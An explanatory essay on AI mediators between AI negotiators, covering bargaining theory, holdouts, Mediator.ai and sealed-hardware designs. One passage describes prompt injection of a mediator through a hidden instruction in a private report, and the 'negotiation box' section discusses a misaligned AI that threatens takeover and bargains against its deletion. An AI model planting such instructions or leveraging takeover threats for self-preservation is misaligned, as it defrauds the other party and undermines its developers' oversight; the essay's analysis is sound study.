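# Neutral mediators between AI negotiators: dividing gains fairly when one side is more stubborn

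## Two representatives, one surplus and a third party

Two parties bargain over how to share a gain that neither can get alone. People have long had representatives such as lawyers, union officials and estate agents bargain for them, and they can now use AI systems. A neutral mediator between AI negotiators is a third party, usually an AI system itself, that hears from both and suggests terms. One reason to use a mediator is that the side whose system concedes less may otherwise take most of the gain, even when both systems are honest and follow every rule.

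AI systems already bargain with each other on a small scale. *Project Deal*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a one-week classified-ads market for the company's San Francisco staff, in which AI systems acted for both buyers and sellers. Neutral mediators between such systems are so far mostly a proposal. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, outlines a design in which the two systems talk through a neutral third-party system. This third system can receive private information from one side without revealing it to the other.

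### The $100

Suppose the owner of a bicycle would sell it for anything above $400, and a buyer would pay anything up to $500. Each sends an AI system to negotiate. The owner and the buyer are the principals, the people for whom someone else bargains, and the AI systems are their representatives. At any price between $400 and $500, both principals do better than with no sale. Their combined gain from a deal, compared with no deal, is called the surplus, and here it is always $100. A price of $490 gives $90 of it to the seller and $10 to the buyer. Negotiating the price therefore amounts to dividing $100, which is available only if the representatives agree.

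The disagreement point is what each side gets if they fail to agree. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) describes the classical problem as the set of payoffs that some agreement could produce, together with the disagreement point. For the bicycle, the set contains every pair of non-negative gains that adds up to $100 or less, and the disagreement point is zero for each side. The mathematician John Nash also set it at zero when he founded this branch of theory, since only gains over the no-deal outcome matter to the bargain.

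Some possible deals waste money. If the representatives agreed on $40 each, $20 would be lost, and both principals could have had more. A deal is efficient when no other deal would give one side more without giving the other less. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) rules out any solution that another bargain would improve on for both sides. Here the efficient deals are those that divide the whole $100. An even split and a deal that gives one side everything are both efficient, so efficiency alone is not enough to choose between them.

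In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) made the same distinction about bargaining in general. He separated the search for mutually profitable adjustments (an insurer saves money and pleases the client by paying cash instead of repairing the car) from the "distributional" part, where more for one means less for the other. A mediator may well help with the search, for example by discovering that the seller has a good lock she no longer needs and the buyer has none. The $100 example covers only the division, where stubbornness is an advantage.

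Schelling also explained why the division is hard to determine. Under any split that gives both sides something, each would have accepted a little less rather than lose the deal, and if the limits are known, so is this. So no split is a natural place to stop. On Schelling's account, whoever makes the concession that closes the deal does so because he thinks the other side won't.

### Refusing to concede

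Stubbornness means refusing to concede for reasons other than one's values or outside options. Schelling imagined a buyer who values a purchase at $20,000 but has firmly resolved to pay no more than $16,000, even though the seller knows what it is worth to him. The buyer has taken a position without lying about his valuation.

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models an obstinate bargainer as a committed type, which has a fixed demand, accepts any offer that meets it and rejects anything smaller, however much it loses by waiting. A representative committed to $90 accepts $90 or $95 but rejects $89. A flexible type would accept less than it demands if waiting would leave it worse off, though it may imitate a committed type for as long as it benefits from doing so. Abreu and Gul distinguish uncertainty about an opponent's "strategic posture" from uncertainty about "fundamentals"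 such as a seller's costs or a buyer's valuation, which were the subject of most earlier work on bargaining under uncertainty.

The definition doesn't require a plan. Schelling thought an observer could seldom tell with confidence whether someone was using such a tactic by calculation, by instinct or by accident. An AI representative might hold out because its principal told it to or because of a habit from its training, but the other representative faces the same choice either way.

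Some commitments are hard to classify as either stubbornness or a change of values. In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. Any higher price would then leave him worse off than not buying, so, as Schelling says, the commitment has changed his true incentives. But the house is still worth $20,000 to him. If the bet counted as a change of values, anyone could turn stubbornness into a value by making such a bet, so manufactured commitments are better classed as stubbornness.

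Stubbornness should be distinguished from other causes of the same refusals, the plainest of which is a good outside option. Suppose a second buyer has offered $430 for the bicycle. The seller now gains $30 even if talks with the first buyer collapse, so her disagreement point is $30 and the surplus shrinks to $70. Her representative should refuse any share below $30, and dividing the remaining $70 equally would give her $65 in total and the buyer $35. She receives more than half of the $100 because she needs this deal less, and most people would hesitate to call that unfair or to call her representative stubborn.

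If the buyer needs a bicycle by Monday and the seller is in no hurry, each day of haggling hurts the buyer more, so his representative has reason to settle sooner. In Abreu and Gul's model, a bargainer is stronger when the other side is more impatient, and also when the other side thinks the bargainer is more likely to be obstinate. As the chance of obstinacy shrinks towards zero, the shares become inversely proportional to the two sides' rates of impatience, provided each side has a rich enough range of possible fixed demands. If the buyer then discounts the future at twice the seller's rate, the seller gets about $67 and the buyer $33, and this gap comes from the difference in patience because almost nobody is obstinate.

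Skill is the quality people most readily confuse with stubbornness. A skilled representative reads the other side's limit correctly, finds better arguments and spots the spare lock. Schelling doubted that such qualities always help in a contest over division, and observed that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate one. Skill can still matter a good deal. In Anthropic's office market, which ran in December 2025 with 69 employees, stronger models obtained better prices and the people with weaker ones did not realize they were losing out, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. It is unclear from the prices alone whether the stronger models judged the other side's limit more accurately or just held their price for longer.

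A mediator who hears "no, $70 is too little" could be hearing any of the four. Evidence sometimes helps because, as Schelling noted, a true claim is easier to prove than a false one. The seller can, for example, produce the second buyer's written offer. But commitments can be documented too. One of Schelling's examples is an agent whose board has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. Such limits are common in real mediations. In its notes for mediators and parties, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law advises a party with limited authority to settle, such as one that needs a board's or an insurer's approval, to tell the mediator and the other side at the outset (UNCITRAL, 2021). The mediator then knows that the limit exists, but it is much harder to find out whether it reflects what the deal is worth to the principal or a wish to be unable to concede.

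### Suggesting and deciding

According to UNCITRAL, a mediator can gather information and suggest terms but cannot impose them, and the parties can usually end the mediation at any time. An arbitrator's decision binds both sides. The same person could in principle do both jobs, but many jurisdictions forbid a mediator from later arbitrating the same dispute unless the parties agree.

An arbitrator can impose a split of the $100 into $50 each, but a mediator can only suggest it. If one representative refuses, the two go back to bargaining as before, though the other side may be a little more anxious. In *Mediation in reputational bargaining*, a mathematical study of mediation between bargainers who may be inflexible, Fanning (2019) concludes that the parties' freedom to ignore a mediator constrains her far more than her lack of information does.

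### Three meanings of "neutral"

A neutral mediator, in the most familiar sense, has no stake in the result. UNCITRAL says in its notes that a mediator should be independent and impartial, with no professional, financial or other interest in the dispute or its outcome. Forethought likewise imagines an AI facilitator that could serve as an arbiter with no stake in what the group decides. But UNCITRAL also allows that the mediator's fee may depend on the outcome, and a mediator who earns more when the parties settle has an interest in their reaching a deal, even if it does not care which one. The quickest way to get a deal is often to press the side that gives way more easily.

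A mediator can also be neutral in that its rule is symmetric, so that swapping the two sides' names, and nothing else, swaps their shares. Nash built a condition of this kind into his theory. If the set of possible bargains looks the same from both sides, his solution gives both the same gain. When each side values money in proportion to its amount, that means equal money profits, or $50 each for the bicycle. Nash read the condition as an expression of "equality of bargaining skill", which he assumed from the start. His formula therefore describes what evenly matched bargainers should expect, not what happens when one is more stubborn.

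The most demanding sense is that the mediator is holdout-proof, meaning the result does not depend on which side refuses for longer. We can test for this by making one representative more stubborn, without changing the possible deals or the disagreement point, and seeing whether the division changes.

A mediator can be disinterested and symmetric and still fail this test badly. Suppose the mediator gains nothing either way and always proposes the midpoint between the two positions. If both representatives open by claiming $90 of the $100, the seller would get $90 under her representative's claim and $10 under the buyer's. The mediator proposes $50 for each side, which looks fair. Now suppose the buyer's representative lowers its claim to $50, hoping to get a deal done, while the seller's representative doesn't move. The buyer's claim now leaves the seller $50, so the mediator proposes the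 midpoint between $90 and $50, which gives the seller $70 and the buyer $30.

The mediator has not favoured anyone. If *s* is the seller's claim and *b* the buyer's, the rule gives the seller (*s* + 100 − *b*)/2, and had the buyer claimed $90 and the seller $50, the buyer would have had the $70. The trouble lies in what the rule takes as its raw material. Every extra dollar that a side claims adds 50 cents to its share, and every dollar it concedes costs it 50 cents. The buyer's representative can repair the damage only by going back up to $90. If both sides learn this lesson, both will make extreme claims and keep to them, and the claims will tell the mediator nothing. (Some arbitration rules avoid averaging for this reason.)

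If a mediator ignores claims and always proposes $50 each, holding out can't change its proposal but may still change the final division, because neither side has to accept. If the seller's representative is committed to $90, it rejects the $50, and the buyer's representative must choose between $10 and nothing. Most representatives would take the $10, leaving the stubborn side with the $90 it demanded.

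Suppose instead that the buyer's representative visibly binds itself to accept nothing less than the mediator's figure. It then becomes a committed type too, though with a more reasonable demand. If one seller's representative in ten is committed to $90, and the other nine settle for $50 once they see that holding out is useless, the buyer gets an average of $45 per negotiation, compared with $10 if he gave in every time. But one deal in ten collapses, costing the two sides an average of $10 per negotiation in surplus they could have shared.

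A mediator that ignores what the parties say will miss some good deals even when nobody is stubborn. If the bicycle's owner really has another offer of $460, she can gain $60 without this buyer, so she will rightly reject a gain of $50. A deal that gave her a gain of $80 and the buyer $20 would have left each of them $20 better off than no deal, but the mediator with the fixed proposal misses it. To find that deal, the mediator has to ask about outside options and believe at least some of the answers. But then a seller with no other offer can claim to have one worth $60, and a mediator that splits the remaining $40 equally will give her $80 as well. Forethought concedes that, under its own design, a party will sometimes benefit from misrepresenting its position to the mediator, unless the designers are willing to give up many good deals.

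Whether a mediator is disinterested depends mostly on who runs it and who pays for it, and symmetry can be written into a rule. It is much less clear whether a mediator between AI representatives can also be holdout-proof. That may require the power to bind the parties, or some limit on which representatives principals can use. The question is which of these kinds of neutrality can be achieved, how, and how many worthwhile deals must be given up to achieve them.

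## Proposals for a neutral agent between AI representatives

People who propose a neutral agent of this kind are mostly concerned with missed deals, and less with stubborn bargainers. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and his neighbour could settle privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay he wrote in a personal capacity while leading a policy team at Google DeepMind, expects AI systems to make it so. In one of his examples, a household with an asthmatic child charges diesel lorries for entering its street, and each lorry's AI system decides whether to pay or take another route. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, also expect AI agents to cut the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, which would make more market designs practical. They leave open whether people would be better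 off overall. Such agents might help the bicycle's owner find her buyer sooner, but the two would still have to divide the $100.

### Searching for a deal

In Forethought's design for automated negotiation, each representative starts by reading the background documents and asking its principal about any preferences it is unsure of. It then predicts how the negotiation will go and picks the strategy that should get its principal the most.

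The mediator talks to both representatives, or to the principals directly. A trusted third party runs it, although for higher stakes Forethought would prefer a cryptographically secure system with open code. The mediator looks for deals that both sides would like and proposes them to the representatives. If something important comes up and a representative can't confidently guess its principal's view, it asks the principal. At the end, the principal receives a proposal and an explanation of the trade-offs, including why a better deal would be hard to get.

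The mediator only makes proposals, which either side can reject. The same sketch includes a separate design for AI adjudicators, which make binding decisions in disputes under contracts the parties have already agreed to.

In the bicycle sale, such a mediator could learn that the seller would take $400 and the buyer would pay $500. It would then have to name a price, and Forethought offers no formula for that. Developers would train the mediator to help everyone reach "fair and desired outcomes" while giving the parties as little reason as possible to misrepresent themselves. They would train the representatives to get good results for their own principals. If firmness gets better terms from the mediator, training the representatives this way will make them firm.

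Mediator.ai, which is already available, has a formula. According to EarlyTerms' profile *Mediator AI*, Ian Clarke, the founder of the peer-to-peer network Freenet, launched it on 20 April 2026. A language model interviews each party separately about what it wants. Clarke found that such models are bad at putting a number on how much someone would value an agreement but good at judging which of two drafts that person would prefer. The system uses many of these comparisons to estimate a score for each draft for each party.

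It then uses a genetic algorithm to search for the Nash solution, the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. The algorithm starts with a batch of drafts, keeps those that score well, combines and alters them, and repeats. An even split of the $100 scores 50 × 50 = 2,500 and a split of $90 and $10 scores 900, so Mediator.ai should propose a price of $450. Either party can reject the proposal.

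Clarke demonstrates Mediator.ai with a dispute between two bakery partners, Maya and Daniel. They had agreed on equal shares, but Daniel took a second job, which also paid the rent on the flat they shared, and Maya now wanted 70%. Mediator.ai proposed 60% for Maya and 40% for Daniel, with a salary for managing the business and a way for Daniel to get back to 50%. Several readers complained that 60% was just the midpoint between the old agreement and Maya's demand. Clarke answered that the other terms were the interesting part and changed how he presented the example. He may be right, since a good package can be worth more to both partners than any single percentage, but Maya still gained 10 percentage points by asking for 20.

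### Keeping the talks secret

A party that tells a mediator its real limit risks the other side learning it. One design, which its proposer had not tested, addresses this by running a language-model mediator inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer's processor. The hardware is meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading the data inside or altering the code unnoticed.

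Outsiders can use a procedure called attestation to check which program the mediator's chip is running. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a key traceable to the chip's manufacturer. Each party compares the signed fingerprint with that of the program it has reviewed. If someone had changed even one word of the mediator's instructions, the fingerprints would differ.

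The parties first approve the code, including the instructions to the language model. Each then encrypts its true position so that only the program in the sealed environment can read it. The model works out whether any agreement would satisfy both parties. In the strictest version it releases only "deal possible" or "no deal", and after a "no deal" the program deletes everything it received. The proposer had AI companies in mind. Each might be willing to slow down if enough rivals did the same, but doesn't want to reveal how far along it is by asking.

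Even a yes-or-no answer about whether a deal is possible can reveal a lot about one party's limit if the other may ask more than once. Suppose the buyer knows only that the seller's limit is between $400 and $500. He reports that he can pay at most $450, is told a deal is possible, tries $425, and keeps halving the range. About seven attempts will locate her limit to within a dollar. To prevent this, the mediator would have to allow each party only one attempt or penalize repeated attempts.

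A "deal possible" answer also leaves the price open. The buyer and the seller learn that some price suits them both, but they still have to bargain over the $100, as they would without a mediator. In a fuller version of the design, a positive answer includes the minimum conditions for a deal. That could help with a complicated agreement between AI companies, but here the seller's minimum condition is a price of $400, and a buyer who learns this is unlikely to offer $450.

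Secure multi-party computation can provide similar secrecy without sealed hardware when the parties know in advance exactly what they want to compute. For example, three colleagues can use it to find out who has the highest salary without anyone revealing a figure. It would also be enough for the bicycle example. A language model becomes useful when the terms are in prose, for example when one company wants an exemption for safety research and another defines safety research differently.

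*Agenda*, a proposal for making deals with AI systems whose goals differ from their developers', describes a "negotiation box" for the harder case in which one of the principals is itself an AI system. To bargain, the AI may have to disclose that it is misaligned and what it could do about it, and the developers may have to disclose their security measures. Either side could then break off the talks and use what it had learned.

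Each side creates a representative it trusts, and the two negotiate inside a secure environment. The result becomes public, ideally with a commitment to honour it, and the parties then destroy the environment and wipe the representatives' memories. The environment protects what the representatives tell each other, but it contains no mediator, so they have to find and divide the surplus themselves.

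*Agenda* acknowledges that the result alone can reveal private information, since the size of each side's concessions gives some indication of its alternatives. The AI system also needs some assurance that the box isn't a trap to make it confess. *Agenda* suggests that developers publish a policy against fake boxes and follow it long enough for the record to appear in later systems' training data.

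### Trusting the code and trusting the rule

Attestation can show that the mediator runs the agreed code, but not that the code is fair. A program that always gives the seller the whole $100 would pass the check as easily as one that gives each side $50.

The parties can read a short formula and decide whether they like it, but nobody can detect a language model's tendency to favour sellers by reading its billions of numerical weights. Even if the parties confirm that the right model is running, they can still have little idea how it will treat them. Forethought lists verifiable neutrality among the unsolved problems for AI adjudicators, and expects people to need a lot of confidence in a system's impartiality before they bind themselves to it for meaningful stakes.

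Attestation makes testing more useful. The parties can give the model a few hundred invented disputes to see whether it treats the two sides alike and whether being stubborn gets a side a better deal. When the real negotiation starts, attestation lets them confirm that they are dealing with the model they tested. The tests are limited by the disputes the parties invent, and a representative may find an argument that none of those disputes contained.

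Secrecy can also make mediation less fair. A party can cheat a language-model mediator through prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in a message so that the model obeys it. For example, the seller's representative might include a line in its private report telling the mediator to treat any price under $480 as an insult. Forethought raises this danger for its AI facilitator of group decisions, and suggests that transparency may be sufficient protection if it lets people search for such abuse. But in a confidential negotiation the buyer can't search the seller's report. Another program would have to inspect it inside the sealed environment, and the parties would have to trust that program as well.

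The negotiation box has a similar drawback. Once the parties have destroyed it, nobody can check whether a lopsided result came from one side's good alternatives or from its refusal to compromise.

### One model in every role

Another objection is that if the mediator and both representatives run on models from one family, they may share its weaknesses. One reader of Forethought's sketch argued that if Claude, Anthropic's model family, handles some kind of conflict badly, every negotiation system built on it will probably handle it badly too, and that if Claude favours certain positions, those systems will too.

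Some shared faults would do little harm to the division. If all three systems like round numbers, the bicycle may sell for $450 when $453 would have been slightly better. A shared preference for one position over another is worse, since the disadvantaged side's own representative may not notice it. The seller also has an advantage if her representative uses the same model as the mediator and the buyer's doesn't. Her representative can test different wordings of its report on a copy of the model to find the one that gets the highest price.

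The usual reply is to use several models. The sealed-hardware design would run different models in parallel and accept a result only if they agree. In the discussion of Forethought's sketch, a defender suggested running older and cheaper models alongside the main one and investigating any disagreements. He was responding to a worry that AI systems might deliberately abuse their role in the negotiations, but the same comparison could expose a bias in one model family.

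Comparing models won't catch a bias that they all share. *LLM Rationalis?*, by Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, compares how people and four leading language models make concessions. The models tended to anchor at the extremes of the range in which a deal was possible, and they showed little variety in their strategies. The study covers negotiators rather than mediators, and newer models may behave differently, but it gives some reason to doubt that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Requiring the models to agree would also let one odd model block a good deal. Taking the middle of three proposals would avoid this, and would usually reduce the damage a single biased model could do.

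### False reports

A user of Mediator.ai gains nothing by claiming to care a million times more about everything, because multiplying all of one side's scores by the same number doesn't change the Nash solution. But she can gain by overstating what she would get without a deal. Clarke acknowledges this but thinks the risk of losing a good agreement discourages it. He claims only that his system leans toward incentive compatibility, where no party can gain by misreporting.

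The risk of losing the deal does little to deter lying when a party knows roughly how much there is to divide. Suppose the seller again invents a rival offer, but knows only that the surplus is either $100 or $50. If she falsely claims that she could gain $40 elsewhere, she gets $70 or $45, instead of the $50 or $25 she would have got by being honest. She keeps the deal in both cases, because the mediator would give up only if her claim were larger than the surplus.

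Forethought hopes for a setup in which lying to its mediator rarely helps the liar, helps only a little or is hard to time correctly. A reader of the sketch questioned whether this was worth attempting. He pointed out that some theorems set a minimum on the value that any bargaining procedure must lose in missed deals if it makes honesty the best strategy. If no procedure can lose less than that, a designer might as well reward complete honesty and accept the loss.

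The replies were tentative. One was that the theorems assume rational players, and real players are not fully rational. If the best lie depends on details that nobody can calculate, people may lie less. Someone else cited the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, a central result on the limits of trade when each side's valuation is private, and hoped that reputation, repeated dealings, and negotiations with more parties and more issues would help. Nobody had a theorem to support these hopes, as the people who voiced them acknowledged.

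The argument from imperfect rationality seems weaker for AI representatives than for people. Forethought wants the mediator's code to be transparent when the stakes are high. A representative with a copy of that code can test thousands of reports against its best guess about the other side and pick the one that gives it the best outcome. The designers could keep the code private, but then the parties couldn't check the mediator's rule.

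Reputation looks more promising. Another reader worried that someone represented by an AI system built to tell the truth would lose out to a person who negotiates for himself and lies. The answer was that an honest representative can still withhold information and can build a reputation for honesty that few individuals have enough dealings to earn. That reputation might make the other side more willing to believe a claim about a rival offer. It would also make a refusal to take less than $90 more believable.

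### Refusals

A mediator could give the stubborn side most of the gain even if both sides tell it the truth. Suppose the seller has no other buyer but has committed herself to accepting no less than $90 of the $100 gain. She truthfully tells Mediator.ai's interviewer that she will walk away from anything less. If the system takes this to mean that smaller shares are worth no more to her than no deal, $90 becomes her disagreement point. The Nash solution then splits the remaining $10 equally, so the seller gets $95, which is more than she demanded, and the buyer gets $5.

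Clarke says the interviewer tries to draw out what lies behind a stated position, and a good question might reveal that the seller would be happy with $60. The interviewer can't do much about a representative that really will refuse $60. Clarke agreed with a critic that the product probably isn't useful in fully adversarial cases, where one side expects to win outright, and said that it helps when both sides suspect there is a deal but can't find it.

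The sealed-hardware mediator has the same difficulty, since each party reports the terms it would accept but may never give its reasons. If the seller's representative insists on $90 and the buyer's on $50, their demands total $140 and the program returns "no deal", even though there was $100 to divide. The program then deletes the evidence that might have shown why the negotiation failed.

The negotiation box is meant for parties with real power over each other, which makes it harder to ignore what each could do without a deal. In one of *Agenda*'s examples, an AI system with a 20% chance of taking over the world offers not to try, in return for a fifth of what is at stake and a promise that the developers won't delete it. If the developers then reveal defences that cut its chance to 5%, its share falls accordingly.

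Matching shares to the chances of winning is only one way to divide the gain. Suppose 100 units are at stake and a conflict would destroy a quarter of them. The developers could then expect 60 from a conflict and the AI system 15, so peace is worth an extra 25. An 80/20 deal, which matches their chances of winning, gives 20 of the extra units to the developers and 5 to the AI system. Equal gains would mean a deal of 72.5 to 27.5. Both sides would also be better off than in a conflict if the AI system held out for 39, or if the developers held it down to 16, and the box doesn't prevent either outcome.

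A party could also try to improve its position by making threats. *Agenda* aims to reward real bargaining power without making it profitable to manufacture threats, but says it doesn't solve the problem of telling real power from manufactured threats. The seller's $90 raises a similar problem. In both cases, a party can create a reason for the other side to give way, and a neutral mediator that takes the reason at face value will leave the other side worse off.

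Krier addresses holdouts more directly. He imagines a developer who needs every homeowner on a street to consent, and one homeowner who demands an absurd price. His remedy is a bargaining club, in which each homeowner privately enters the least she would accept and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone gets the same payment if the deal goes through, so Krier argues that inflating one's minimum can only put the deal at risk.

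This isn't quite right if everyone has to agree. Suppose three homeowners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000. A common payment must be at least $30,000 to satisfy them all, so the third owner's entry sets it. If she enters $40,000, she gets it, as long as the developer can afford $120,000 in total. The club may restrain the other two, but the most demanding member still gains by demanding more. The club also makes the homeowners more stubborn as a group, because a take-it-or-leave-it offer leaves the developer no room to bargain.

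Krier also suggests charging people for the prices they name. An owner who says her house is worth $10 million to block a project would have to pay a regular tax on that amount, and a coalition that vetoes a project would have to compensate the people who lose by the veto. The charges would apply equally to someone who lies about her valuation and someone who just won't budge, so a mediator wouldn't need to tell them apart. But they would also fall on an owner who truly loves her house, and someone would need the power to collect them. Krier says such institutions can be voluntary, but an owner who plans to hold out has little reason to join one.

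## What would count as a fair split

Mediator.ai uses Nash's formula, and Forethought's design doesn't specify a formula. Any mediator that proposes a price has to use some standard, even if it is only a language model's unstated tendency to favor certain splits. For the bicycle, the best-known standards all give the seller and the buyer $50 each, as long as every extra dollar is worth the same to both.

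They give different answers once the two principals value money differently. Suppose every extra dollar is still worth the same to the seller, but the buyer values each extra dollar less than the one before. Let *s* be the seller's share and *b* the buyer's, so that *s* + *b* = 100. The seller's utility, a number that measures how much she values an outcome, is *s*, and the buyer's is √*b*. If they reach no deal, both have a utility of zero.

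| Standard | Condition | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest product of utility gains | *s* × √*b* is as large as possible | $66.67 | $33.33 |
| Equal fractions of each side's best gain | *s*/100 = √*b*/10 | $61.80 | $38.20 |
| Equal utility gains | *s* = √*b* | $9.51 | $90.49 |
| Equal money | *s* = *b* | $50.00 | $50.00 |

Utilities in this theory describe choices between gambles. The buyer would be just as happy with a certain $25 as with a coin toss for $100 or nothing, because half of √100 is √25. The seller would want a certain $50 in place of the same toss. The buyer is therefore risk-averse, and the seller is risk-neutral.

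### The axioms behind the formulas

The product formula is the Nash solution, which Nash derived from four axioms, or conditions that a reasonable solution should meet. Two are efficiency and symmetry. The third is scale invariance, which means that multiplying one side's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant, leaves the deal unchanged because the new numbers describe the same choices. Inflating all of one's scores in Mediator.ai this way is therefore pointless. The fourth is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that if some possible deals disappear but the solution is still available, it remains the solution.

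Only the product formula meets all four. If we rescale both utilities so that the deal with the largest product, $66.67 and $33.33, is worth 1 to each side, no possible deal has utilities that add up to more than 2. Nash encloses the possible deals in a larger set that has the same limit and stays the same if the two sides swap places. In that larger set, efficiency and symmetry require the deal worth 1 to each. The original set is smaller but contains this deal, so by independence the deal is the solution there too.

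Nash defended independence with a thought experiment. If two rational people agree a certain bargain is fair, they should be willing to promise not to try for some of the other possible bargains, and the promise shouldn't change what is fair.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that replacing the independence axiom with monotonicity gives a different set of four axioms that also leads to exactly one solution. Roughly, monotonicity means that if new deals become possible and neither side's best possible outcome changes, nobody should end up worse off.

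The Nash solution can leave one side worse off when a new option appears. Suppose two firms must agree on a project and can't pay each other but can choose by lottery. One project gives the first firm $100 and the second nothing, another does the reverse, and a third gives each $75. If both firms are neutral about risk, Nash picks the third. Now someone finds a project that pays the first firm $100 and the second $70. Nash switches to it, and the second firm loses $5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead gives each firm the same fraction of its best possible outcome. Here that means a lottery between the new project and the one that pays only the second firm, which gives each an expected payoff of about $77.

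But monotonicity has a drawback too. In the bicycle sale, the seller's best gain is $100 and the buyer's is 10 units of utility, and under Kalai–Smorodinsky both get 61.8% of their best. Suppose a law now forbids any price above $480. Neither side expected a price that high, and the Nash solution still gives the seller $66.67. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, however, her best gain falls to $80, and her share drops from $61.80 to $54.16. A mediator that uses this standard therefore has to know the best each side could get, and the parties have a reason to argue about deals that neither expects.

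Ehud Kalai characterized the egalitarian solution in 1977. It gives both sides the same gain in utility and satisfies independence and monotonicity, but not scale invariance. Splitting the money equally doesn't require knowing either side's utilities. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) notes that no axiom is universally accepted. Each standard already has a theorem behind it, so a mediator can't settle the choice between them by proving one.

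### Fear of losing the deal

The Nash solution gives the seller twice as much as the buyer. The formula is symmetric, so the difference comes from how much each side fears disagreement.

If the two sides split the gains at $50 each, the seller would accept about a 2% chance of losing the whole deal to get one more dollar, because that dollar adds 2% to her utility. The buyer would accept only about a 1% chance. Moving money towards the side that would accept the bigger risk increases the Nash product until the two risks are equal. This happens when the seller gets $66.67 and the buyer gets $33.33, where each would accept a chance of about 1.5%.

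Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved the general result in 1981. As *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) restates it, a bargainer who is more averse than another to every risk gets worse terms than the other would against any given opponent. This holds for both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, so switching between them can soften the effect, as it does here, but won't remove it.

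Tolerance for risk is part of how a person values outcomes, so a risk-tolerant person isn't necessarily stubborn. But both traits show up as a willingness to let the deal fail. Someone who badly needs the bicycle and can't afford another will be afraid of losing it, so the formula gives him less. Many people would want a fair mediator to give him more.

The best defence of the formula is that it was meant to estimate what each side can expect from bargaining. If the seller would get about $67 without a mediator, she has little reason to accept $50 from one. The Nash solution is therefore a good guess at what both sides will accept, but it does little to answer the complaint that the bolder side gets too much.

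Rausser and Simon also show that the link with risk aversion doesn't always hold. The Nash solution depends on how a bargainer feels about risks that include bad outcomes, especially no deal. Suppose a second buyer values each dollar equally up to $40, as the seller does, but is far more cautious than the first buyer about gambles between larger sums. The Nash solution gives him at least $40, compared with $33.33 for the first buyer. His caution about large sums doesn't hurt him because he is bold about losing small ones. A mediator that asks general questions about someone's taste for risk could easily miss this.

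Caution can even help when the deal is risky. In *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, Roth and Rothblum (1982) studied agreements that may leave a player worse off than no agreement. For instance, if the bicycle's frame could be cracked, a cautious buyer might need a lower price for the purchase to be worthwhile.

It is also odd that risk should matter when the $100 is certain. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, discuss the usual explanation, that the risk lies in not knowing what the other side will do. They object that Nash's model doesn't include the chance of a breakdown. They also point out that the standard theory of utility mixes up how someone feels about risk with how much an extra dollar means to him.

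In an alternative theory proposed by the economist Menahem Yaari, people value money they are sure to get in proportion to its amount, and their caution shows only in how they weigh probabilities. Volij and Winter prove that if both sides are risk-averse in this sense, making one of them more risk-averse doesn't change the Nash solution. The bicycle's buyer and seller would then get $50 each. So the $16.67 depends on which theory of risk the mediator's designer uses.

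With AI representatives, the mediator also has to know whether it is measuring the principal's attitude to risk or the representative's. If both principals have the buyer's square-root utility, the Nash solution gives them $50 each. But if the seller's representative answers the mediator's questions as though only the average payoff mattered, she gets $66.67, even though she is as afraid of losing the sale as the buyer is. Asking the principals directly would help, provided they answer candidly.

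### Utilities without a common scale

Equalizing utility gains to protect the timid side requires comparing one person's utility with another's, and there is no accepted way to do that.

In Nash's example of barter, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. By Nash's numbers, Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. This doesn't mean that Bill did better, because we could double all of Jack's numbers, so that he gains 10, and they would describe the same preferences.

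The egalitarian solution depends on the scale chosen for each side's utilities. The seller gets only $9.51 in the table because her utilities run up to 100 and the buyer's run up to 10. If we multiply his by 10, she gets $61.80, and if we multiply them by 100 instead, she gets $99.02. The buyer's preferences are the same in all three cases, so a mediator that is free to pick the scale can justify almost any split.

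Mediators can avoid this by using a rule that ignores scale, such as Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky. But such a rule also ignores real differences in what is at stake. In an example from Volij and Winter, two players divide 50 poker chips, each worth one cent to whoever gets it. In a second version, each chip is worth two cents to one of the players. If each player's utility is proportional to money, any scale-invariant rule must divide the chips the same way in both versions. With 25 chips each, the players make 25 cents each in the first version, but 25 and 50 cents in the second.

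The usual argument for scale invariance is that a mere change of units shouldn't affect the split. Volij and Winter observe that the axiom goes further than this argument, because it also applies when the facts change. A scale-invariant mediator therefore can't give someone more on the grounds that the deal really matters more to her.

The other option is to assume a common scale and defend it. An equal-money split uses dollars as the scale. This is attractive for simple sales because it is easy to check and doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk. But it treats a dollar as equally important to a student and a millionaire, and it is of little use when a deal contains terms the parties can't easily price, such as the route back to equal ownership in Mediator.ai's bakery example.

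### A mediator that asks only for directions

Even a scale-invariant rule needs the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities to be right. Suppose a language model records the buyer's utility as *b* instead of √*b*. Both versions rank larger amounts above smaller ones, but the Nash solution gives him $50 with *b* and $33.33 with √*b*. Gupta and colleagues point out that such distortions can arise when someone fits numbers to people's comparisons, as Mediator.ai does, or when a party exaggerates.

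One proposed mediator works without utility values. It starts with a draft deal, described by numbers such as prices, dates or budget shares, and learns in which direction each party would most like to change it. The parties don't have to state this direction, because the mediator can work it out by suggesting small changes and asking each party whether it prefers the new draft, the old one or neither. It can find each party's favourite deal in the same way.

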